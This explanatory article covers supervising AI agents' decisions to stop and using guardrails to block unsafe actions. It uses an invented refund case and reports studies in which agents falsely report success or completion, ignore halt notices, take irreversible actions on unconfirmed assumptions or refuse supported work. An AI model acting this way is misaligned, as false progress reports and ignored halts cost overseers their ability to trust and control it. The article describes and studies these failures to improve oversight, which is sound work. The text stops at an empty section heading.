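# When an autonomous agent may end its task: supervising the decision to stop and blocking unsafe actions

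## Two permissions an agent needs: to act and to stop

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until its run ends. Such agents repair software, check servers and answer customers, often with nobody watching each step. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, names two control questions that every such agent faces: which action to take next, and whether it has already done enough. The agent therefore needs two permissions, one to carry out the action it proposes and one to declare its task over.

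In their usual configuration, 13 of the 17 agent frameworks surveyed in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) leave the decision to stop to the model itself. The model may then end the task before meeting its goal. In one run recorded in the paper, an agent working on a simulated telecom support task measured a connection speed of 27.5 Mbps, although the task required at least 200. It then called the tool that signals completion, which ended the run.

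### The agent loop

A language model on its own only writes text. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, uses the word harness for the program around the model that turns its replies into actions. The harness is ordinary software: it runs the tool calls, keeps the record and ends the run. The loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far.
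2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. The harness runs each requested tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats.
5. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness takes its text as the final answer and ends the run.

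One pass through the cycle is called a turn here, though Joshi calls it a step and uses "turn" for the whole stretch of work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a four-turn run in the documentation for its agent-building kit. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a login module. In turn one, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. In turn two, it reads the two relevant files. In turn three, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In turn four, it reports in plain text that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The run ends there because the reply contains no tool call. OpenAI documents nearly the same loop for its own kit, except that a reply can also hand the conversation to a different agent.

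The harness stores the agent's actions and the results the agent saw as a run record, which research papers also call a trajectory or trace. In the login example, the record contains the output of the passing tests, so a reader can use it to check the agent's last message. The output directly supports "All three tests pass", but three passing tests are not quite enough to show that "The bug is fixed".

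Joshi treats the model as untrusted, so its reply is "a request, not a decision". This makes outside control possible, because every tool call goes through the harness before it runs, and so does the final answer. A builder can therefore put one check between steps 2 and 3 and another at step 5.

### The action guardrail and the stopping supervisor

The check between steps 2 and 3 is an action guardrail: a control that rules on a proposed action before the harness carries it out. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, gives a compact definition of one, as a function

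F: (history, action) → (verdict, risk, confidence, explanation).

The guardrail checks each action (the tool, its arguments and the raw command or web address) along with the agent's earlier actions. It needs this history because some harmful sequences consist of steps that look harmless individually. For example, an agent might read a file of passwords, encode the contents and send the result to an outside server, and a check that examines one command at a time could allow all three steps. Yang's guardrail has four verdicts. ALLOW and WARN let the action run, BLOCK stops it, and REVIEW refers it to a person or to a second policy. Refusing an action does not have to end the run. In Anthropic's kit, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

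At step 5 the builder can place a stopping supervisor, which decides whether the agent may end its task in the way it proposes. The harness calls it when the agent offers an ending, and again after each refusal. Liu's version reads a task contract, fixed before the run, that states what the agent must show for the task to count as complete; a ledger of the evidence that the tools returned; and a certificate, in which the agent ties each claim in its answer to entries in the ledger. It returns either "complete" or "continue" with reasons. The supervisor checks whether the evidence supports the ending, not whether the ending is true. Liu argues that a failed check does not prove that the agent has run out of options, so a separate part of the system judges whether the agent is stuck.

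Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports both controls through hooks, which are checks that users add and the harness runs at fixed points. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call and can allow it, deny it, ask the user, or defer it so that another program can collect an answer and resume the run later. A Stop hook runs when the agent has finished responding and can make it continue working. Either hook can block by exiting with code 2, which prevents the tool call in the first case and prevents the agent from stopping in the second.

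This difference matters most when the control itself breaks down. A guardrail that fails closed withholds permission when it cannot reach a verdict, so the action does not happen. Yang's guardrail returns REVIEW in that case. A stopping supervisor that fails closed forces the agent to keep working, and the fault may never clear. Liu accepts that risk, and any internal error in his verifier yields "continue". Anthropic does not accept it in Claude Code, which by default lets the agent act or stop when a hook crashes. Users can reverse this default for PreToolUse but not for Stop, because the agent cannot repair a hook that will not run.

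### A disputed $40 charge

An invented case shows how the two controls differ. A customer tells a shop that it charged her $40 twice for one order. The shop's agent has to find out whether it did and refund any duplicate. The agent can read the order, list the entries on her card, ask the payment processor for the status of an entry, issue a refund, and pass the case to staff. The shop allows refunds only to the card that paid, and only up to the price of the order.

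The customer's card shows two entries of $40. One may be a temporary hold, an amount the bank sets aside before the shop collects it. If the shop never collects it, the hold lapses and the customer can use the money again. In a settled charge, the money has already moved. The shop owes her $40 if both entries are settled charges, but if one is a hold, a refund gives $40 away.

Suppose the agent reads the order, lists the entries, and replies that the second one is a hold that will disappear in a few days, without asking the processor for its status. Both actions were permitted look-ups, so the guardrail was right to approve them, but the claim that closes the case is still unsupported. A stricter guardrail wouldn't help much, because it would run only before tool calls and the reply contains none. The shop could sensibly require a status look-up before any refund, but that rule wouldn't apply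 here because the agent issued no refund.

Now suppose the agent does the work properly. The processor reports that both entries settled under the same order number, and the order's price was $40, so the double charge is well established. The customer then says she has closed that card and gives the number of another, and the agent calls the refund tool with the new number. The shop's rule forbids this, however strong the evidence of the double charge. If the harness consults a supervisor only at the end, the money will already have left. The supervisor might even approve the ending, because the run record would fully support the message "The shop charged you twice and I have refunded $40 to your new card."

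### How a run can end

The agent in this case can finish in several ways, and completion is only one of them.

- Completion: the agent claims to have done what the task asked. It reports, say, that both charges settled and that it has refunded one.
- Abstention: the agent reports that it cannot establish the answer, for example because the processor has no status for the second entry, and closes the task without one.
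- Escalation: the agent hands the task to a person, with a report of what blocks it. The closed card is a natural occasion.
- An exhausted budget: the run reaches a limit on turns, time or money.
- A halt ordered from outside: a person or another system tells the run to stop.

Runs also die of crashes and network errors, which nobody proposed or ordered.

Completion, abstention and escalation are all endings that the agent proposes, so a stopping supervisor can rule on each of them. Abstentions need checking as much as completions do, because "the status is unavailable" is also a claim, and it has no basis if the agent never requested the status. An escalation may only pause the task, as in OpenAI's *Running agents*, which describes runs that wait for an approval and then continue.

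A supervisor should not be able to block a halt from outside. In Claude Code, for example, Stop hooks do not run after a user interrupts the agent. A harness can enforce a halt by refusing to run any more tools, but a halt that reaches the model as text is a request, which the model may ignore. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment on this weaker form. An agent is partway through a read-only health check of a server when a halt notice appears in the output of its first or second command. The experiment measures how many commands the agent issues afterwards and whether its final message mentions the halt or the reason for it.

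A budget limits cost only roughly. Claude Code compares spending with the cap after each response arrives, so a run can overshoot by the price of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. A budget also doesn't show whether the task is complete. In the login repair, a cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the agent edited anything. A cap of three would have stopped it after the repair, with all the tests passing, and the harness would have reported the same error because no turn remained for the final message. Wang and colleagues class such caps as a "backstop, not evidence of task completion".

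The harness therefore needs to record how each run ended. Joshi proposes a rule that every stretch of work ends with exactly one recorded reason, and warns of harnesses that handle an error internally and then record the run as completed. Wang and colleagues found a related gap in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. When its model sends text without a tool call, the harness marks the run FINISHED, although it has a separate status, STUCK, for agents that cannot proceed. A count of finished runs will therefore include some in which the model merely stopped calling tools.

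### Two errors for each control

Each control can make two kinds of error. A false accept allows something that the control's standard should have stopped, and a false reject stops something that the standard should have allowed. For a guardrail, the standard is the set of rules about actions. For a stopping supervisor, it is whether the run record supports the proposed ending. If the agent guesses that the second entry is a hold and the supervisor approves the guess, that is a false accept even if the guess is right, because the run record didn't support it.

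| Control | False accept | False reject |
|---|---|---|
| Action guardrail | The refund goes to a card that did not pay. The shop carries the loss if the person asking was not the real customer. | A permitted refund to the paying card fails. The customer waits, and staff issue it by hand. |
| Stopping supervisor | The case closes on an unchecked claim that the second entry is a hold. If both charges settled, the customer is out $40. | The agent has confirmed both entries and must keep working anyway. The shop pays for the extra turns, and the customer waits for her answer. |

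The shop will notice extra turns on its bill and blocked refunds in its staff's queue sooner than it notices a wrongly closed case. That case looks like any other closed one until the customer writes again, and she may not, because she was told that the money would come back by itself.

When the supervisor falsely rejects a stop, the guardrail also has more actions to check, because the agent keeps acting and each further action could do harm. Claude Code limits this by overriding a Stop hook that has sent the agent back eight times in a row. The count restarts whenever the agent calls a tool, so the limit lets an agent stop if it keeps repeating its answer, but not if it keeps finding new things to try. In the second case, the agent runs until its budget is gone or somebody halts it.

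A low rate of false accepts is therefore weak evidence on its own that a control works. Liu points out that a rule that always returns "continue" would never approve an unsafe completion, but would be useless. He separately reports how often each method refuses an ending that the evidence supports. Similarly, a guardrail that blocks every refund would block all the forbidden ones.

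## What makes an ending justified, and what makes it correct

An ending is justified if evidence in the run record supports every claim in it, and correct if those claims are true, regardless of what the agent saw. A stopping supervisor's standard is justification, so an ending can meet that standard and still be incorrect.

Suppose the agent in the disputed-charge case ends with the message "The shop charged you twice, and I have refunded $40." The refund went to the card that paid, so it broke no rule. The claim of a double charge is justified if what the agent read supports it, and correct if the second entry was a settled charge rather than a hold.

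| | The shop did charge twice | The second entry is only a hold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked the processor for the status of both entries | Justified and correct. The processor reports two settled charges, and both did settle. | Justified but incorrect. The processor reports two settled charges because it has mislabelled the hold. The shop gives away $40. |
| The agent read only a summary page | Correct but unjustified. The page lists two entries of $40 without their status. The agent guesses that both are charges and happens to be right. | Neither. The agent makes the same guess and mistakes a hold for a charge. The shop gives away $40. |

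Within each row, the run record is the same in both columns. Someone with only the record can therefore tell whether an answer was checked or guessed, but not whether a guess was correct.

Philosophers draw a similar line between true belief and justified belief. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, begins with earlier accounts in which knowing something requires that it is true, that the person believes it, and that they are justified in believing it. Without good support, a true belief "may as well be a lucky guess", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*. For agents, justification is judged from the record, not from a state of mind. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, point out that this record shows what information the agent had and what it did, but not what the model relied on. An ending can therefore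 count as justified even if the model would have given the same answer without the evidence.

### Evidence as a set of possible states

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, give "supports" an exact meaning. Let S be the set of states the world might be in. The agent's evidence, σ, is the set of states in S that could have produced what it observed. A claim φ is also a set of states, namely those in which the claim is true. There are three possibilities:

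- If σ ⊆ φ, the claim is true in every state that remains possible, so the evidence shows it true.
- If σ ∩ φ = ∅, the claim is true in none of them, so the evidence shows it false.
- Otherwise the evidence leaves the claim open.

In the dispute, each entry is either a charge (C) or a hold (H), so S = {CC, CH, HC, HH}. The claim that the shop charged twice is φ = {CC}. The summary page fits all four states, so it leaves the claim open. If the processor reports that the first entry is a charge, σ shrinks to {CC, CH}, and the claim is still open. If it then reports that the second entry is also a charge, σ becomes {CC} and the claim is shown to be true; a hold would give {CH} and show it to be false. An ending is justified when σ ⊆ φ for every claim φ it contains.

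### Trust in the record

Under a strict reading of this definition, a justified ending is always correct. The true state always belongs to σ because it produced the observation, so a claim that holds in every state in σ must be true. The mislabelled hold caused trouble only because the list of four states assumed that the processor never errs. If S also includes states in which the processor errs, two reports of "settled" no longer show that the shop charged twice, since a mislabelled hold could have produced them too. The agent would then need a second source, such as the bank, which can also be wrong. Somebody has to decide which errors to ignore, and whether an ending is justified depends on that decision.

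Liu states that his supervisor's guarantee holds only if the task contract lists everything that matters and the software that writes the evidence ledger records tool results accurately. His verifier compares digital fingerprints of the ledger, which can reveal a mismatched or altered record but not one that was false when it was written.

The standard of evidence must also define what an observation can establish. Lin and colleagues require evidence about the exact item concerned, so the amount of one charge does not establish the amount of another, even if the two are equal. By that standard, an agent that checks the first entry's status twice and gets "settled" both times has no evidence about the second entry. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's system for investigating failures in its infrastructure, sets a similar condition for searches that find nothing.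 An empty result counts against a hypothesis only if the query completed and had the right target, time range and permissions, and a query that times out is not evidence either way.

Under Zhao and colleagues' standard, an agent may act on a claim that its observations have not confirmed if the user has settled the question when asked, or if the agent discloses its doubt while the user can still undo the action.

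### How agents act on claims their evidence leaves open

Zhao and colleagues tested agents against this standard. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, assuming that exactly one reservation matches the name. If two match, the agent should ask which one the user means, because cancelling is permanent. The researchers wrote 16 tasks of this kind and varied what the search tool returned. They tested 36 older agents (35 in the condition with a note) and three of the newest models, with about 80 runs per agent in each condition. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out the action.

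| What the search returns | Claim that one record fits | Older agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record exists, and the search lists it | Shown true | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Two exist: only the first | Open | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Two exist: the first, with a note that others may match | Open | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| Two exist: the first, with the limit stated in the tool's description | Open | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
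| Two exist: the first, with a count of two | Shown false | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two exist: both | Shown false | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A count of two is enough to refute the claim, yet the older agents still acted in more than half of those runs. They could have found the second record with one search. Older agents rarely acted in runs where they opened it, but acted in about three quarters of the runs where they did not. Because the agents chose whether to open the record, this difference does not prove that opening it made them stop. When the search count included the second record, the newest models always opened it and never acted.

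But when there was no sign of a second record, the newest models acted in at least 93% of runs. Zhao and colleagues attribute this more to the tool than to the agent. The tool's description resembled that of a search that returns every match, so an agent that trusted the description had reason to think it had seen them all.

User claims that contradicted the records made agents less likely to act in one set of tasks and more likely to act in another. In a second set of tasks, a user might ask the agent to delete a folder and add "It is empty", although the folder's record counted one item. The 27 older agents that acted reliably when such a claim was true acted 28% of the time when the record contradicted it, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. In the reservation tasks, when the search counted two matches, adding "There is only one" raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78% among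 the 18 agents that acted reliably on a single match. The researchers suggest that older agents test a claim about the record they are about to change, but accept a claim about any other record unless they can see that record.

The same gap caused errors in a simulated shop. The researchers took 87 retail tasks from an existing benchmark and gave each customer a namesake with the same zip code. The benchmark's lookup returns only the first match. When it returned the namesake, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations and completed the task in 10%, compared with 65% when there was no namesake. The researchers also tried a lookup that withheld every account until the user gave a matching street. In runs where the simulated user knew her street address, this raised completion to 66.5%, about the same as without a namesake. They did not test it with a user who lies about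 the street or has forgotten it.

These experiments measure irreversible actions, not endings, and the absolute rates depend on a one-sentence system prompt. They matter for endings because a closing message can contain the same unstated assumption. When the search returns only one of two reservations, the run record supports "I cancelled a reservation for Sophia Silva" but not "I cancelled the reservation you meant."

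### Why a supervisor usually cannot judge correctness

A supervisor that reads only the run record cannot tell apart two situations that produce the same record. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for actions. If every available look-up returns results with the same probabilities in two situations, any agent is equally likely in both to act before asking its first question. If the records are only similar, the two probabilities of acting differ by at most the total variation distance between the records, which is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of possible records.

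An added check that reads the record has the same limit, because it reduces acting by the same amount in both situations. The experiment supports this. When the researchers told agents not to choose between matching records and the search returned only the first match, every older agent acted about as often when two records matched as when one did, within 9 percentage points.

A supervisor would need the true answer to approve a lucky guess and refuse an unlucky one, and finding that answer is usually the agent's task. The supervisor can judge whether an answer is supported without knowing the true one. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) describes a rule that does this for small artificial puzzles. Each puzzle is a table with one missing field, which the model can look up with a single call. The rule tries every legal value for the field. It classes a definite answer as unsupported if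 the model didn't make the call and different values lead to different correct answers.

Bronder applied the rule to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, in 64 cases where the missing value mattered. The rule flagged 21 answers, 10 of them wrong and 11 right by luck. After the rule supplied the missing value, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones, which now had support. The nearly even split doesn't show how often agents guess right elsewhere, because Bronder designed the puzzles so that a guess could be right under one hidden value and wrong under another.

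A coding agent can usually check its work by running tests, but Ghosh and colleagues note that an agent investigating a real infrastructure failure has no equivalent check. They scored Meta's system afterwards by comparing saved runs with outcomes that human responders had reviewed. It identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases, while its average score for grounding claims in evidence was 80%. A well-supported report can therefore miss the cause, and an investigator can also name the right cause while overstating the evidence for it.

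In *HESP* (2026), an agent sorts through computer alerts and proposes a cause. During the run, the controller accepts the proposed cause if its score is at least 0.8 and the agent cites at least one current observation that supports it. For evaluation, a separate verifier that knows the true cause also requires the proposed cause to match it. The agent never has access to that verifier.

### When the end state is open to inspection

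In some tasks, the harness can check the result directly. In the login repair, it can run the tests again. In the dispute, it can query the processor to see whether a $40 refund exists. If a reliable check confirms a claim, the claim is correct. The check's result also enters the record, so the claim is justified too.

An inspection can establish only what can be determined from the inspected state. For example, the existence of a refund does not show that the shop owed it. An agent can also reach the right state and then report it incorrectly.

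Designers of simulated tasks can go further and score the final database, because they know what it should contain. This scoring still misses faults in how the agent got there. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, that had earned perfect scores for their final state and final message. In 48 of them, the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. Some breaches were minor, such as writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports that about 27% of GPT-5's successes and more than three quarters of a Mistral model's successes failed at least one of six requirements for procedure and communication.

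Both counts mix missing evidence with other faults. Lin and colleagues measure missing evidence separately, using 131 simulated tasks that each call for a single action, such as a refund. They ran five recent models, each in two harnesses. Depending on the model and harness, agents lacked the required evidence in 37% to 67% of the runs where they tried to act. The scoring counts such a run as a failure even if the customer was owed the refund. When agents gathered the evidence before acting, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time, so the main weakness was in how agents investigated.

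Knowing the right answer does not replace checking the evidence. In one of Liu's experiments, a comparison arm that had access to the right answers still accepted 144 of 288 endings that the evidence did not support.

### The case for requiring justification

One reason for an agent to check, even if its guesses are usually right, is that staff can audit the decision later. If the agent recorded the processor's reports, they can reopen the case and see why the shop refunded $40. To review a guess, they would have to do the investigation again.

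Another is that luck does not repeat reliably. Suppose that 100 customers report two entries, and in 90 cases the second is a hold. An agent that always answers "hold" is right 90% of the time, but it fails all ten customers whom the shop owes money. If a fault at the processor later causes many more double charges, the agent's accuracy will fall sharply while its run records look the same as before. An agent may also give an unsupported answer in one run of a task but not in another. In a larger experiment by Bronder, the model attempted each of 256 puzzles twice, with different random seeds. It gave unsupported answers to 31 of them, but made the mistake only once in 29 of those 31, so one good run would have been weak evidence that the next would also be good.

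When other work depends on the answer, the strongest reason is that errors spread. If five independent guesses are each right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time. In Ghosh and colleagues' setting, engineers keep looking when an investigation is unresolved, but a plausible, unsupported cause can send them to the wrong system and delay the repair.

### The case against requiring it

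Gathering evidence takes money and time. If the agent guessed correctly that a customer is owed $40, the customer gains nothing from an extra look-up. The evidence-checking supervisor in Liu's experiment used on average 0.90 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds of model time per run than the main comparison system, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. Those tasks used simulated tools that answered at once, whereas in the dispute, the most convincing proof that an entry is a hold is that it lapses, which can take days.

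Collecting evidence can also cause harm. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents a lookup that returned both customers with the same name, the agents changed the wrong account less often, but they revealed the other customer's data in 30% to 39% of conversations.

Requiring evidence can also block correct work. Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorize, and to ask if several records match. Seven of the 36 older agents then usually acted when one record matched and mostly stopped when the search counted two. But 16 acted in at most a quarter of the runs in which the search showed a single, unambiguous match. Outside supervisors can make the same mistake. In Liu's experiment, a language model that reviewed the full record mistakenly refused to let the agent finish in 21 of 66 runs that had begun with all the evidence in place. His own verifier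 never did so, which suggests that how often this happens depends heavily on how the supervisor judges the evidence. Bronder did not measure how often his rule would require unnecessary checks in ordinary use.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds against letting an evaluator's negative verdict cancel an agent's conclusion. In its example, an agent correctly finds a security flaw by sound reasoning. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but finds no error in it. The best defence of deferring to the evaluator is that the agent cannot tell good warnings from bad ones, and most are good. Agolli replies that the process that keeps or drops the agent's conclusions may respond to signs of sound reasoning that are unavailable to the process that assesses those conclusions. The evaluator's overall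 record is also a poor guide to its reliability when it disagrees with the agent. Agolli concludes that a negative verdict should lead to more checking, a more qualified report or a delay, but that the agent need not give up its conclusion.

This argument is a stronger objection to a supervisor that deletes answers than to one that returns "continue", which asks for more checking. The difficulty remains when no further evidence is available, but the agent can then weaken its claim to fit the evidence it has. "Your card shows two entries of $40, and I could not confirm whether the second has settled" is justified if the agent asked for the status and got none. In the set notation, this enlarges φ instead of shrinking σ. But an agent could also avoid difficult work by making every claim this weak. A supervisor that checked only whether the evidence supported the claim would let the agent keep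 closing cases without finding out whether the shop owed anyone money.

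## How agents end their runs when nobody checks

In 13 of the 17 frameworks that Wang and colleagues surveyed, the model decides when its task is over, and in three, ordinary code decides. The documentation of the last one, CrewAI, describes a cap on iterations but no rule for normal completion. The researchers picked widely used frameworks by hand, so 13 out of 17 is not an estimate for agent software in general. They also read the source code of five harnesses that run inside products such as voice assistants and home automation, and all five check whether the model has called a tool.

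### The signals that end a run

The frameworks in the survey use several kinds of signal, and some combine two of them.

- No further tool call: this is the rule in OpenAI's and Anthropic's kits, described earlier.
- A completion tool: the model calls a tool whose only purpose is to end the run. Hugging Face's smolagents has one for submitting the final answer.
- A marker in the text: the harness searches each message for a fixed phrase that means the task is done. CAMEL, a framework for conversations between agents, does this.
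- A condition in code: the builder writes a rule, and the harness evaluates it. Dify, a tool for building workflows, can end a loop this way.
- A counter: the harness stops after a set number of steps. The default is 20 in Vercel's kit and 5 in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel.

The first three show only that the model chose to stop. The first can be wrong about that too, because a model that pauses to write a progress note ends its run without having chosen to stop. A condition in code can test the task itself, but somebody has to write a new one for each task, while a signal from the model works for any task.

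Wang and colleagues compared some of these rules on scripted two-step tasks in scheduling and customer support, with eight models and 576 runs per rule. Under the first rule, every text reply had to carry a tag naming the stage of the task, and the harness ended the session if the tag was missing or marked the task complete. Agents finished 40.8% of the tasks. Missing tags ended 22.7% of runs, and false claims of completion ended 1.6%. Under the second rule, the harness checked only for tool calls, and agents finished 53.8%. Most of the other runs stalled because the agent wrote to the user when it should have acted, and the user had nothing to add.

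Under the third rule, the harness checked the state of the simulated environment and sent the agent a message to continue if the task was unfinished. Agents finished 81.1% of tasks when the message also allowed them to fill in missing details with defaults, but only 40.8% when it did not. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who decides when to stop, because the wording of this message made as much difference as the choice of rule, and the first rule came with extra instructions that the second did not need.

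### Progress reports during a task

A model's signal would be a reasonable basis for stopping if models reliably tracked their progress on a task. Wang and colleagues' main experiment tests this on the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers. They instructed the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or nothing left to do. To find the correct tag for each message, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The state doesn't show which of the first two tags is correct, so they accepted either one before the agent had acted.

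Eleven models attempted all the tasks. Four of them usually left out the tag. The table shows how often five of the other seven reported the right stage.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

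GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, a data format, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its own. The researchers' strict reading of the tags gave Astra 0% at every stage, and a harness with a strict reader would have found no valid report from it. For these two models, the table uses the researchers' second reading, which removes the wrapper first.

The older models reported their progress badly partway through a task, but most of their errors would not have ended a run early. Among the five models that did worst in the middle stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage the task had already passed, and the rest marked the task as complete too soon. The accuracy of a model's reports also doesn't determine whether it completes the task. In one run, GPT-5.5 completed the task although both of its reports along the way were wrong.

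The newest models made the opposite error and kept reporting that work was unfinished after the task was complete. Some of this caution may be justified. Excluding tasks that end with a transfer to a human, GPT-6 Astra had 42 opportunities to report completion before the customer had said anything to suggest that the problem was solved, and it took none of them. The simulator's state already met the goal at those points, but the agent could not read that state. The researchers scored whether each report was correct, so an agent that waited for confirmation lost marks.

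The pattern also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 5 reported completion correctly 63.6% of the time in the telecom tasks, but 98.8% of the time in a set of scripted conversations that the researchers wrote. The other models also made different kinds of errors in the scripted conversations. They mostly omitted the report or called a tool when they should have reported, and seldom named the wrong stage.

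The scripts let the researchers change what the agent saw without changing how much work remained. In one test, after the agent had completed the first of two steps, the researchers removed the tool for the second and added a field indicating that another system would handle it. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The tag may have meant only that the model had nothing left to do itself, which would be true. But a harness that treated the tag as "the user's task is finished" would still have closed the case with the second step undone.

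Asking the agent again did not correct false reports of completion. In a separate set of unfinished tasks, the researchers asked six models directly about the task's stage after they had wrongly reported completion. All 820 answers repeated the error. Even when the researchers deleted the wrong report from the conversation before asking, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time. The same question worked well when a model had only left out its tag, so a harness can use it to recover a missing report, but there is little reason to trust it as a check on a report the model has already made.

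### Claims of success that fail a hidden test

Errors in progress reports matter less if agents check their work properly at the end. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a setting where agents can check their work. An agent receives a research paper, its authors' code and a new virtual machine, and must get the code running. The 51 tasks come from machine learning, computer systems and scientific computing, and each has a time limit of between 10 and 60 minutes. The agent finishes by writing a report that gives the status as SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED. A hidden test then runs a short version of one of the paper's experiments on the machine and checks the output.

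The researchers ran five models in the OpenHands harness. The best, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 51% of the tasks, and the worst, GPT-5.4-Mini, passed 7.8%. Of the 181 failed runs, the agent itself ended 102, and in 60 of those it reported SUCCESS. Time or step limits ended the other 79.

| Model | Runs the agent ended, of 51 | Of these, failed the test | Failed after reporting SUCCESS |
|---|---|---|---|
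| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 28 | 15 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 32 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 42 | 17 |
| All five | 161 | 102 | 60 |

These counts also show that reports of SUCCESS were unreliable. Agents ended 59 runs that passed, one of them with the status PARTIAL, so at most 58 reports of SUCCESS were correct, while 60 were false. At least a fifth of these reports were false for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and at least 17 out of 20 for GPT-5.4-Mini. A single rate for all agents would hide this difference, and all five models predate GPT-6 Astra. Reports of PARTIAL were much more reliable, since 32 of the 33 runs that agents ended with that status failed.

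The 60 false claims are incorrect endings, but a supervisor's job is to stop unjustified ones, and the number of those could be higher or lower. The agents had instructions to run "a simple smoke test", a quick trial to see whether the software runs at all, and not to run the paper's full experiments. An agent that followed these instructions had some support for its claim, even if the hidden test then required a component that the trial never touched. An agent that checked nothing but happened to leave a working machine counts as a success, even though its decision to stop was unjustified. The study does not measure how many of the 59 passing runs ended that way.

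### How premature stops look in the run record

A premature stop is one that the agent declares before the evidence supports it. A supervisor has no hidden test, so it has to recognise a premature stop from the run record. The table sorts premature stops into three patterns by what that record contains, and adds a fourth pattern in which the agent fails to stop. The examples come from the disputed $40 charge.

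| Pattern | In the run record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nothing that bears on the claim | The agent says the second entry is a hold without asking for its status. |
| Wrong target | A result about something else | The agent asks for the status of the first entry and draws its conclusion about the second. |
| Weak check | A result about the right thing that leaves the claim open | The agent confirms the amount and order number of both entries, but not whether they settled. |
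| Finished but unreported | Enough evidence, and no ending | The agent refunds the duplicate, then keeps looking up entries until its budget runs out. |

The telecom run described earlier, in which an agent measured 27.5 Mbps and declared the task complete, fits none of these rows. The agent made the right check, but the result contradicted its claim. This should be the easiest kind of error for a supervisor to catch, provided the task contract includes the required speed.

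#### No check made

In DeployBench, agents ended 102 failed runs themselves. In 16 of these, the agent made only a trivial check: it imported a package, printed a program's help text, ran a toy example or only wrote the report. All 16 came from GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok-4.20. In the other 86, the agent made a meaningful check by running some real part of the software, so a supervisor that asked only whether the agent had tested anything would have approved most of the failures.

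Claims without any basis are more common in *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body. The agents work in simulated houses on tasks such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. An agent sees one first-person image per step and gets no message about whether an action worked. To end the run properly, it must submit a report with a status such as "success", "fail" or "on". The researchers score two things separately: whether the house ends up in the required state, and whether the agent both achieves that state and reports it correctly.

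The study tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks each and examined ten of them in detail. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, submitted a false report in 69.9% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful of the ten, did so in 24.6%. For each model, 65% to 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had moved no closer to the target and had changed nothing that mattered to the task.

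Chen and colleagues note that a model might sincerely misjudge the situation or might use the report just to end the run, and they cannot tell which from their data. A supervisor does not need to know the reason. It lacks the simulator's measure of progress, but it can check whether the agent ever tried to operate the lamp it claims to have switched on.

Some of these tasks require the agent only to report the state of something in the house, such as whether a device is on. GPT-5.4 ended with the state in view in 92.8% of these tasks but reported it correctly in 72.0%. When the agent misreports a state that is in view, the final image in the record shows the true state, so a supervisor would have to interpret that image to find the error.

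#### A check on the wrong target

One DeployBench task concerns AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model by training a small number of extra parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's code library and wrote a test that applied it to a toy model. The test passed, and the agent reported SUCCESS. The hidden test instead ran the paper's training script on 64 examples for three steps. The script crashed immediately because it needs the huggingface_hub package, which the agent had not installed.

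This ending looks sound because the run record contains a test that did pass. To see the problem, a supervisor has to compare what the agent tested (the library) with what the task was about (the experiment). Wang, Qian and colleagues recommend that agents use the paper and its code to work out a completion check, a short run that covers the experiment and its main dependencies. A task contract written before the agent starts could include the same requirement.

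#### A check weaker than the requirement

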